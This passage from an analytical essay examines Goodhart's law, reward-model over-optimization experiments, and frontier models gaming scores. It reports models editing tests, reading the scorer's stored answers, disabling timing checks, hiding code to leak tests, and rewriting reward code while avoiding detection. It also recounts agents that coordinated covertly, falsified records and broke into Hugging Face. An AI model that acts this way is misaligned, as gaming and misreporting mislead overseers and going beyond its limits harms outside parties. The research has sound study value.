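|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1, evenly spread | Exponential | rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1, evenly spread | Power law | rises, then falls |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | keeps rising, and the proxy becomes an excellent guide |
| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | rises, then falls, but only after much more selection |

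They also give a rough rule for how much selection is too much when true value is bounded and the error follows a power law. If the correlation between proxy and true value is ρ, nobody should select a smaller fraction of the options than about √(1/ρ² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, that limit is nearly half the options, or about one bit of selection. With 0.99, it is the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. By this rule, a system can select too hard while still being very far from a maximizer.

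The rule is stricter than necessary because it concerns the point where proxy and true value become negatively correlated among the selected options. A few huge errors can make that correlation negative while average true value is still rising. A direct calculation from the model, with an overall correlation of 0.99 and an error density that falls as x^−3.5, shows the correlation turning negative when about the top 11% of options are selected. Average true value keeps rising until about the top 3.5%, or nearly 5 bits of selection, where it peaks at 0.97. It then falls to 0.83 after 10 bits and 0.53 after 20 bits.

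If true value also follows a power law, the trouble begins much later. In one case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, it begins at about 22 bits, rather than the 8 or so given by the rough rule. If both distributions are normal and the correlation is 0.99, they expect the proxy to remain informative until selection reaches roughly the top two in 100 billion, or about 35 bits. Average true value keeps rising even after that.

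In the power-law case, the average true value after 20 bits of selection is 0.53, still above the 0.5 average with no selection. When the error is independent of the true value, selection can lose its earlier gains but can't push the average below this baseline, because a better option is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass the threshold. If ordinary behaviour is safe, heavy-tailed errors of this kind make optimization useless rather than catastrophic. A catastrophe requires a proxy that overrates bad options in particular, as the smile count does when it is highest for molecular faces.

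El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an extreme case of this. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heavier for worse options. As selection gets stronger, the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommender system. Users have a fixed taste, but what they ask for drifts towards what they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the proxy's correlation with true satisfaction is 0.8. The candidate that the proxy ranks highest has a true score of 986, while the best candidate scores 56,539. They don't consider this compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a proxy can correlate well with true satisfaction across many candidates and still rank first one that is far worse than the best.

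Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend the analysis to errors that depend on the true value. If both are normally distributed, the average true value among options that score above a high threshold m is approximately

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the true value, b is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. The expected true value rises with m as long as a + c, the covariance between the proxy and the true value, is positive. So when the true value and the error are jointly normal, stronger selection never does harm if the proxy is positively correlated with the true value.

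The result is very different in their heavy-tailed example, where true value averages 1 and can't go below 0, and the largest errors occur mostly where true value is low. Among options that score above m, average true value is roughly (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b now sets how quickly the error's tail falls. At m = 10η, this average is about 0.01 if b is 3 and 0.001 if b is 4. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a lighter tail makes the harm worse, the reverse of what earlier work found for independent errors.

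That conclusion depends on measuring optimization by the threshold. With a lighter tail, fewer options reach the same threshold, so getting there takes more selection. In this example, the fraction of options that score above m is also roughly (η/m)^(b−1). Under strong selection, average true value is therefore about equal to the fraction selected, with either tail. Ten bits of selection reduce it from 1 to about 0.001, and each further bit halves it. In this model, a system can destroy nearly all true value while it is still far from the maximum.

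*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies language models trained on human feedback with a KL penalty. It shows that if the reward model's error has light tails, developers can get as much true value as they like by weakening the penalty. If the error has heavy tails, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The paper does not show that training would find these policies. Its use of "catastrophic" is also milder than the word's use in debates about AI risk, because it means only that the benefit of the training is lost.

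Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of actual reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. They warn that later sources of reward may differ, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. Maier and colleagues expect the worse case for general-purpose systems.

Designers can't avoid heavy-tailed errors just by capping the score. The error is the score minus the true value, so if an option gets the maximum score of 1 but is worth minus a million, the error is a million and one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that the tail of the error may therefore depend less on the proxy than on how bad the worst outcomes are and how often they occur among the options. Measuring the scores alone would not reveal such an error, because the harmful option has the same score as one that is really worth 1.

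## How real quality changes as trained models are optimized harder

Researchers can't determine from mathematics alone whether a real proxy's errors resemble the harmless cases or the harmful ones. They can test this by optimizing a model harder against a flawed proxy, if they can also measure the true objective. Few human aims can be scored reliably, so these experiments use simulators, school mathematics, or a second AI model in place of human judges.

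### A model in place of human judges

Much of the later work builds on an experiment at OpenAI. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Following true quality throughout the optimization would take a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. Its scores were the true objective by definition. The experiment went as follows:

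1. A language model from the GPT-3 family wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model, which had 6 billion weights, marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, learned from 90,000 of these labels and served as proxies.
4. The researchers optimized the language model's answers against one proxy at a time, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and recorded the gold scores.

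The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, in nats, these curves fit the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The original model's average score is 0. α sets how quickly the score rises, and β sets how quickly the benefit wears off. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell only after more optimization.

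Keeping the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of ln 1,000 − 0.999, or about 5.9 nats, so d, its square root, is 2.43. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, the gold score is 2.43 × (1 − 0.25 × 2.43), or about 0.95. The score peaks at 1.00 when d is 2, which takes only about 150 answers and is a KL divergence of 4 nats, or just under 6 bits. It falls back to 0 when d is 4, which takes about 24 million answers.

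Whatever the values of α and β, the best-of-n curve returns to its starting level at four times the KL divergence of its peak. A few hundred draws can therefore be enough to lose some of the benefit, but losing all of it takes an enormous search. The formula has some predictive support, because Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

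Results for individual questions vary widely around the averages. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 100, it was a muddled sentence about tornadoes, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment can't measure any harm that comes from them.

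Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain and the same damage. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard different methods optimize. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence from the original model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

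Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh labels collected as the model changes. If they do this k times at equal intervals, and α and β stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning adds βd ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows over-optimization but the gains shrink with each round.

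### Whether more capable systems do more damage

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, kept each proxy reward fixed and made the agent more capable. They wrote nine flawed proxies for simulators of road traffic, the response to Covid-19 and insulin dosing, and for the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy they trained networks of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest. As the networks grew, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those five it fell abruptly, because beyond a certain size the networks switched to a different strategy.

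In one traffic task, the network controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The true objective is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Smaller networks merge, which slows the other cars a little, while larger ones keep the car stopped on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway, and merging would slow them all from 100 to 95 km/h. If the car merges, the average speed of the 21 cars is 95. If it stays on the ramp, the average is 2,000/21, or 95.2. Staying on the ramp scores higher on the proxy, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

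This is edge instantiation on a small scale. The proxy gives one car's delay very little weight, and that delay becomes extreme. Finding the trick required a somewhat larger network and ordinary training.

Pan and colleagues also varied capability in other ways. In a version of Riverraid, more training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant, so someone watching only the proxy would have missed the decline.

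Whether a result in these experiments counts as harm depends on the true objective the researchers chose. In the insulin task, the larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true reward fell because it measured the patient's expected costs, at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, though many patients would call the safer treatment an improvement. In the Covid task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but the true reward included a political cost that the proxy left out. The three traffic cases are clearer examples of harm.

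Gao and colleagues found no such effect of size in language models. They optimized two models, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, against the same proxy, and were surprised that the larger one didn't over-optimize more. It started with better answers and gained less from the optimization, but the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

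The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Pan and colleagues compared agents at the end of their training, whereas Gao and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far from their starting points. The larger language model moved less in the same number of training steps. The tricks probably also differed in kind. The smaller networks didn't find the strategy of stopping the car on the ramp, but a language model of either size can write a long, confident answer that a reward model overrates.

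*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, and found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Greater capability therefore seems to worsen over-optimization when the exploit is hard to find, but not when any model can find it. Gao and colleagues say their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that their curves may not hold for models that can.

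The abrupt changes make it harder to rely on watching a system and stopping it when things get worse, since the behavior of smaller networks was little help in predicting that of larger ones. Pan and colleagues tried to detect the change by comparing each network's actions with those of a network they trusted. Each of their detectors scored below 60% on at least one of the five test tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

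### Why the true reward turns down

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same rise and fall in small artificial worlds, such as grids and trees. They drew pairs of reward functions at random, took one of each pair as the true reward, and made 10 proxies by blending the two in different proportions. They calculated how the true reward changed as they optimized each proxy harder, up to its exact maximum.

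Across 30,400 data points, the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. In the rest, the true reward was highest when the proxy was at its maximum, so even a perfect maximizer of the proxy would have lost no true reward. The percentage depends on how the researchers sampled the worlds and rewards, and it counts every fall, however small, so it isn't an estimate of how often real systems fail.

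Their explanation describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The achievable combinations of these frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function increases steadily in one direction. If the proxy's direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, a step in the proxy's direction raises both rewards. But eventually the policy reaches a face and has to move along it.

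A hiker wants to go north, but her faulty compass shows north-east as north. In open country, she still gets 71 metres further north for every 100 metres she walks. Then she reaches a fence that runs 20 degrees south of east. Following it east takes her 42 metres north according to the compass for every 100 metres she walks, so she follows it, but she actually moves 34 metres south.

Each new face slows the proxy's gains further, so the rate of gain can show when to stop. If the proxy's direction is off by at most θ degrees, further progress can turn harmful only when the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its gain where no face blocks the way. The hiker's compass is off by 45 degrees, so she should stop when walking 100 metres takes her less than 71 metres in the compass's direction. Along the fence it takes her only 42, so she stops there.

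When Karwowski and colleagues applied this rule, it prevented every fall in true reward. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of world, because it stops optimization as soon as reward could fall under any true objective within the allowed angle. The rule also requires an upper limit on θ, so it may not protect someone who underestimates how wrong the proxy is.

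### What has held up on newer models

The rise and fall also appears when quality is measured by known solutions instead of another AI model's opinion. *From Curiosity to Caution* used several reward models to choose among answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As the number of answers grew, accuracy first improved and then got worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct training on comparisons, with GPT-4's verdicts used as the gold score.

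True quality doesn't have to fall, though. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* says that as n increases in best-of-n, true quality can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper's claim that no other pattern is possible for any bounded true reward is too broad. If quality rises, falls and rises again as the proxy score increases, the average quality of the chosen answers can do the same as n increases. The claim does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases.

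The same paper shows that a small flaw in a proxy can be enough to make best-of-n do worse than a softer selection rule. In one test, the proxy matched the true score exactly except among its top 5% of answers, which it ranked in reverse. With 50 draws, there is a 92% chance that at least one answer comes from that top 5%, and best-of-n then picks from it. From about 50 draws on, a softer rule with a well-chosen setting scored 10% better than best-of-n. Choosing that setting requires a sample of true scores.

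More comparisons make a proxy safer to optimize, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the OpenAI experiment with a gold model of 70 billion weights, newer proxies and up to 8,192 draws. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and found that the highest gold score grew in line with the square root of ln M. (For the smallest proxy, ln M itself fitted almost as well.)

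In Aouad and colleagues' theory, the KL divergence that a developer can usefully use grows like ln M, where M is the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data allows about one more bit of optimization. Choosing among twice as many answers with best-of-n also takes about one more bit, so a developer needs roughly twice as many comparisons to do it without over-optimizing. In the theory, doubling the gain in quality takes about four times as many bits, which would mean going from a thousand comparisons to something like a trillion. Aouad and colleagues did not test this with human preferences or by training a policy.

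Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had weak evidence for their conjecture that two reward models with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons would hold up equally well under optimization, and it now looks doubtful. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models that reason in writing before giving a verdict with others that answer at once. The reasoning models did better on fixed tests but usually worse as the training signal for another model. Partly trained reward models sometimes produced better results than fully trained ones. Larger reward models did better even when they were bigger than the model they were training, which agrees with the 2022 result.

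### How much was lost

In the best-of-n example above, it took millions of draws to lose all the gains. Reinforcement learning can leave a system worse than at the start. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained policies in five settings, each with a proxy that tracked the true reward well under ordinary behaviour. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

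| Setting | Original policy | Trained on the proxy, no penalty | Trained with the best penalty for leaving the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Reinforcement learning is a guided search, so it can reach behaviour that the original policy would almost never show. Human drivers, for example, hardly ever stop and stay on a ramp. A proxy that is reliable for ordinary behaviour has not been tested in such cases.

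The last column is encouraging. In all five settings, a policy could improve on the original by optimizing a flawed proxy, as long as it stayed close enough to ordinary behaviour. But Laidlaw and colleagues picked the best strength for each penalty by looking at the true reward, which a developer usually can't do. The kind of penalty also mattered. In the pandemic and glucose tasks, penalizing unusual actions, as RLHF does, brought no real improvement at any strength. In the glucose task, a policy can give slightly less insulin each time, so that no single dose looks unusual, and still push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual situations, such as those blood sugar levels, worked much better.

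The chatbot result has the same weakness as the sponge question. The researchers used a larger reward model as the true objective, and they didn't train a policy on it for comparison because they found that enough optimization could exploit it too.

These experiments count against the claim that an imperfect proxy does harm only under a near-perfect optimizer. Quality can start to fall after tens or hundreds of draws, even though the number of possible answers is astronomically larger. The experiments are much weaker evidence for catastrophe, because the systems had very little power to act. At worst, a chatbot could write nonsense or a driving policy could delay simulated traffic. For best-of-n, the fitted curve does fall without limit as d grows, but this extrapolates far beyond the data used to fit it, and a very low gold score only means a very bad answer.

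The damage from over-optimization therefore depends heavily on what the system controls. In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues used the patient's health as the true objective and a proxy that put saving money on insulin first. A policy with that priority could kill someone if it ran a real insulin pump, without any plan or any power beyond choosing the next dose.

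## What frontier models do when a score can be gamed

Laidlaw and colleagues trained their policies on the same flawed proxies that later produced bad behavior. A commercial model encounters most scores only after training, when a user or tester gives it a task with its own measure of success. Researchers have recorded how frontier models, the most capable of their time, behave when that measure has a loophole.

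Frontier models often cheat when a score can be gamed, but that alone is little evidence for or against the third premise. Where they stop matters more than how often they cheat. A model that takes the first loophole that passes and then stops behaves like a satisficer. A model that already has a passing answer and keeps looking for a higher or surer score, by more and more drastic means, behaves like a maximizer.

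### Tasks with no honest way to pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. They took problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of short puzzles, and SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real software projects, and changed the tests that check each program's output so that they contradict the written instructions. In the "one-off" version, they altered a single expected answer, so that a function that should return 2 must return 3 to pass. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected answer.

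The models were told to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any wrong test. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, but there the models had no tools and couldn't have edited the tests.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. They wrote programs that recognized a test and returned the answer needed to pass it, changed their answer after a certain number of calls, or produced a value that counts as equal to anything. Zhong and colleagues tried reversing all edits to the tests before scoring. This worked well against Claude Opus 4.1 but left the other tricks available, which illustrates Arbital's point about patches on a small scale.

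This experiment shows how readily models give up a pass, but not whether they would keep pushing for a higher score, because a program can't do better than pass all its tests. In one variant, a model could end the task by flagging it for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks then fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's fell much less. Flagging a task didn't count as passing it, so unless GPT-5 saw flagging as another way to succeed, it usually gave up the pass once it had an accepted way to stop, which a maximizer of test results would not do.

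The chess experiment by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), which Maier and colleagues cite, has the same limitation. The models that exploited the game's software did something more drastic than play a dubious move, but a chess player can't score higher than a win.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* covers more ordinary work. In one of its eight settings, a sales assistant is short of its quota on the last day of the quarter and can reach it only by logging a sale that doesn't count, such as a colleague's. In another, one of the files that describe the assistant's tasks is empty, and the checking program tests only the answer's format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and made up a summary of an article that didn't exist. Every frontier model in the study sometimes gamed its task in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet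 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

### Scores without a ceiling

Testers can see whether a model keeps pushing a score up only if the score can keep rising. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, includes some tasks with such scores. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks whose scores stop at 1. It cheated more than 43 times as often, in at least 30% of runs, on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks where scores can exceed what honest work could achieve. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run.

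o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench for reasons other than having more to gain. It could read the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and may have prompted it to try. The tasks were also harder, and o3 worked on them with different supporting software. METR mentions all of these explanations and doesn't choose between them.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scorer checked the program's output against a correct answer and timed the program. o3's program searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the step the scorer needed to time it properly. As a result, the scorer recorded the program as correct and as taking almost no time.

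No program can score higher than a correct answer in zero time, so o3 came very close to the maximum of this proxy, and it did so with one short piece of code. A system that can reach the scorer may need only one good trick to get near a maximum, though critics usually assume it has to optimize extremely hard. o3 reached an extreme score by mundane means, whereas the molecular faces are extreme in both score and means. The score no longer indicated whether the program would be fast in real use, which was the true objective. METR nevertheless considers the cheating it has seen fairly harmless, because it is easy to detect. In this case, o3 described the trick in a comment inside the program.

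The near-perfect score also doesn't show that o3 was optimizing for the highest score available. Returning a stored answer is very fast, and faking a believable time would have taken extra work. METR's search for cheating favoured extreme cases. On RE-Bench, the testers began with runs that had suspiciously high scores, so they could have missed a model that faked a modest improvement. They then read every run in the three groups of tasks where they had found cheating, and many of the further cheating attempts they discovered had failed.

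A year earlier, researchers had needed special training to get a model to interfere with its scoring. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Anthropic trained Claude on a series of tasks that it could game, then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward. Claude rewrote that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, and in some of those it also tried to avoid detection. By 2025, testers were seeing models interfere with scorers in routine work. In METR's tests, for example, o3 replaced the grader for a set of programming-contest problems with one that passed every solution. The two results measure different things, since Claude was changing the source of its own reward and o3 earned no reward from METR's grader.

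People seldom do this. METR also paid human experts to attempt its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knows of only one who cheated in the way the models did. A quantilizer that drew its plans from those people would rarely have cheated either. (People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few of them did.)

### Whether stronger models cheat more

Zhong and colleagues found that the models with the highest scores on the original programming problems generally cheated most on the impossible versions. Part of this may be due to the measurement, which counted a cheat only when it passed the tests, so a weak model that tried to cheat and failed looks honest. They also found more cheating on the impossible versions of easy problems than of hard ones, and suggest that a model has to understand a program fairly well even to cheat on it. But Claude Opus 4.1 and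 Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7, so developers can evidently reduce at least the kinds of cheating they know about while improving a model.

The rise in specification gaming after reinforcement learning was also uneven. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found an average increase of 301% in its coding settings but only 43% in the others. Most of the models had done much of their reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. If training had given them a general drive for high scores, the increase would probably have been more even. The pattern looks more like habits that carry over best to similar work, although models with more training were also better at completing the harder coding task, which may explain part of the difference.

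A model that thinks for longer has more opportunity to search for a high-scoring plan. All six models in that comparison gamed their tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more thinking led to less gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often when they answered with no written reasoning, so in those cases the gaming can't have come from a long written comparison of plans.

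The clearest sign of growth comes from METR (2026), which detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same way. METR was trying to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the measurement uses over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

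| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (the usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and nobody knows whether the model could have completed those tasks honestly. The choice of method would hardly have mattered if the model had cheated only on short tasks that it could also do honestly.

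Some of the model's methods took more effort than using an answer left in plain view. In one task, it could submit trial versions of its work before the final one, and it hid code in them that revealed information about the secret tests. This gained it a pass on a task with a fixed set of tests, which is no higher a level than simpler methods reach.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the main model involved was an internal-only research model and that the models were running with reduced safeguards.

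Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Each agent had to break into a practice target through one particular weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. By the estimate of the test's own makers, 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. They hadn't intended this.
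2. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some with impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
3. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task without breaking into anything.
4. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted those flags. But the agents had read the research paper on the test and believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by the wrong route.
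5. They therefore spent days looking for ways to fool this imaginary check, for instance by falsifying their own records.
6. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

The investigators looked more closely at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in getting at the scorer or information about it, and for about 60% that was the main motive. About 30% mainly wanted solutions to their tasks or records of other agents' attempts. These figures are rough, because the investigators had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classify the agents' reasoning and had no time to check its work carefully. The same model had also powered about 5% of the attackers.

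The models were looking through Hugging Face's datasets partly for answers that would let them pass, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. But many agents already had a flag that would pass and were trying to find out how to get it accepted.

These agents already had a loophole that worked when they went on to something far more drastic, but they thought the scorer would almost certainly reject their flags. As they saw it, they hadn't yet found a cheat that passed, whereas Soares's broom was already almost certain of success when it flooded the workshop. One of the agents had also planned to interfere with the scorer as an extra safeguard, but it dropped the plan shortly before handing in its work. It was more than 90% sure of its flag's value, and it estimated that the extra step would help in less than 5% of cases and might spoil its work in more than 20%.

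A perfect maximizer that knew how OpenAI's scorer worked would have submitted its flag on the first day and left Hugging Face alone. The agents did more damage because they were wrong about the scorer. The damage also came without the high score that accompanies it in the mathematical models. During the period the investigators studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the check they imagined, and they often had only a vague idea of how the attack would help.

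People have drawn opposite lessons from this. On the more worrying reading, it shows that an AI doesn't have to be a maximizer to use drastic means for a trivial end. The agents attacked another company to pass a test, often after writing in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

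On the milder reading, the agents were hunting for loopholes in a faulty test. OpenAI had given agents with hacking skills a set of tasks that often couldn't be done, and in some cases several days to work on them. Fortune quotes a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis and thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He said it was exploring what it could do and was fairly cautious about it. An attack that obtains information about a scorer is also very far from an extreme optimum such as a universe full of tiny faces.

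The impossible tasks explain why the agents began looking for a cheat, but not why hundreds of them carried on when the search led into another company's computers. A person with an impossible exam question might look for a copy of the marking scheme, but few would break into the examiner's office. The graver reading is stronger on this point, and it gives limited support to the claim that the catastrophe argument doesn't need a near-maximizer. The agents were persistent, numerous and well equipped, and they ignored a boundary that they recognized, but none of that implies that they would have kept going once they believed they had passed.

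### Several motives for the same behaviour

An agent that tampers with a scorer may be trying to get the highest score it can, repeating something that worked in training, or treating the task as a puzzle where unusual solutions are welcome. METR points out that its scores never reach the models as reward, which makes Turner's distinction between specification gaming and reward optimization hard to apply here. METR suspects that the models learned to cheat for reward in training and carried the behaviour over to tests that look similar.

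Asking the model whether its plan is what the user intended helps only a little. o3 answered no 10 times out of 10 about its plan for the graphics program, but on some other tasks it reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. Telling it not to cheat made almost no difference on one RE-Bench task, and it still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the testers presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. These results rule out simple misunderstanding in many cases, but they don't show what o3 was trying to achieve, and it may have guessed that the consequences were invented.

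Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had another motive, which was to help the group. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would tell the others something about the scorer. An agent that cared only about its own score would volunteer only if it expected to fail anyway, and some of the volunteers did reason that their chances were already close to zero. But others helped without any benefit to themselves, and described this in their reasoning as altruistic. One researcher told the METR investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain some of this behavior.

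Where a system stops would depend on which of these motives it has. A system with a habit of getting tests to pass would have no reason to continue after a pass, while one that wants the highest possible score would continue for as long as it could raise the score or make it more secure. An agent that works for a group might continue after finishing its own task. In a pass-or-fail test, all of these motives can produce the same cheat. One clear case from such a test is therefore enough to show that models will use drastic means without being anywhere near a maximum, but these tests can't show whether a model would go to the maximum if it could.

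That would require a task in which a small cheat is enough to pass and a more drastic one scores higher still. The sales assistant's task is already close to this, because the assistant can log enough invalid sales to reach its quota or to go past it. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* counts a run as gamed as soon as the total reaches the quota, so its measure doesn't distinguish an assistant that logs one invalid sale and stops from one that logs every invalid sale it can find.

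## Whether trained networks plan and pursue goals consistently

A sales assistant that logs every invalid sale it can find might be comparing plans by the sales totals they would produce, or it might be repeating a habit. Its behaviour alone may not show which. Researchers have looked for planning inside trained networks and tested whether a model's choices consistently follow the same goal. People who favour the habit explanation expect little internal search and goals that shift with context. Their opponents expect models to search more and pursue goals more consistently as they become more capable.

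### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Like the goals Turner describes, a mesa-optimizer's objective can differ from the reward.

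The definition depends on what happens inside a system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer did the searching.

Hubinger and colleagues worried that a network that runs its own search might take extreme actions, well outside what its programmers intended, to maximize its objective. They assumed that such a network will have a coherent goal, but acknowledged in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. Evidence that a network plans is therefore not yet evidence that it has a stable goal.

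### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, a chess program similar to AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone. It takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. On its own, the network reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

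In one of their puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to capture it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network foresees the checkmate, it should be using information about h4 when it chooses the knight move. The researchers tested this with activation patching:

1. They made a small change to the position that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected a weaker network, so that simple rules of thumb would mostly miss it.
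2. They ran the altered position through Leela and saved its activations, the numbers that the network computes along the way.
3. They ran the original position again, but at one layer they replaced the activations for a single square with the saved ones.
4. They measured how much less likely the correct move became.

Replacing the layer 10 activations for the square of the player's own next move, h4 in this puzzle, had an average effect large enough to reduce the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, replacing the activations for the next most sensitive square would on average reduce it only to about 37%.

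Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small program that learns to read one kind of information from a network's activations. It identified the player's next move after the current one with 92% accuracy. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights was only 15% accurate, so most of the information must have come from what the network had learned.

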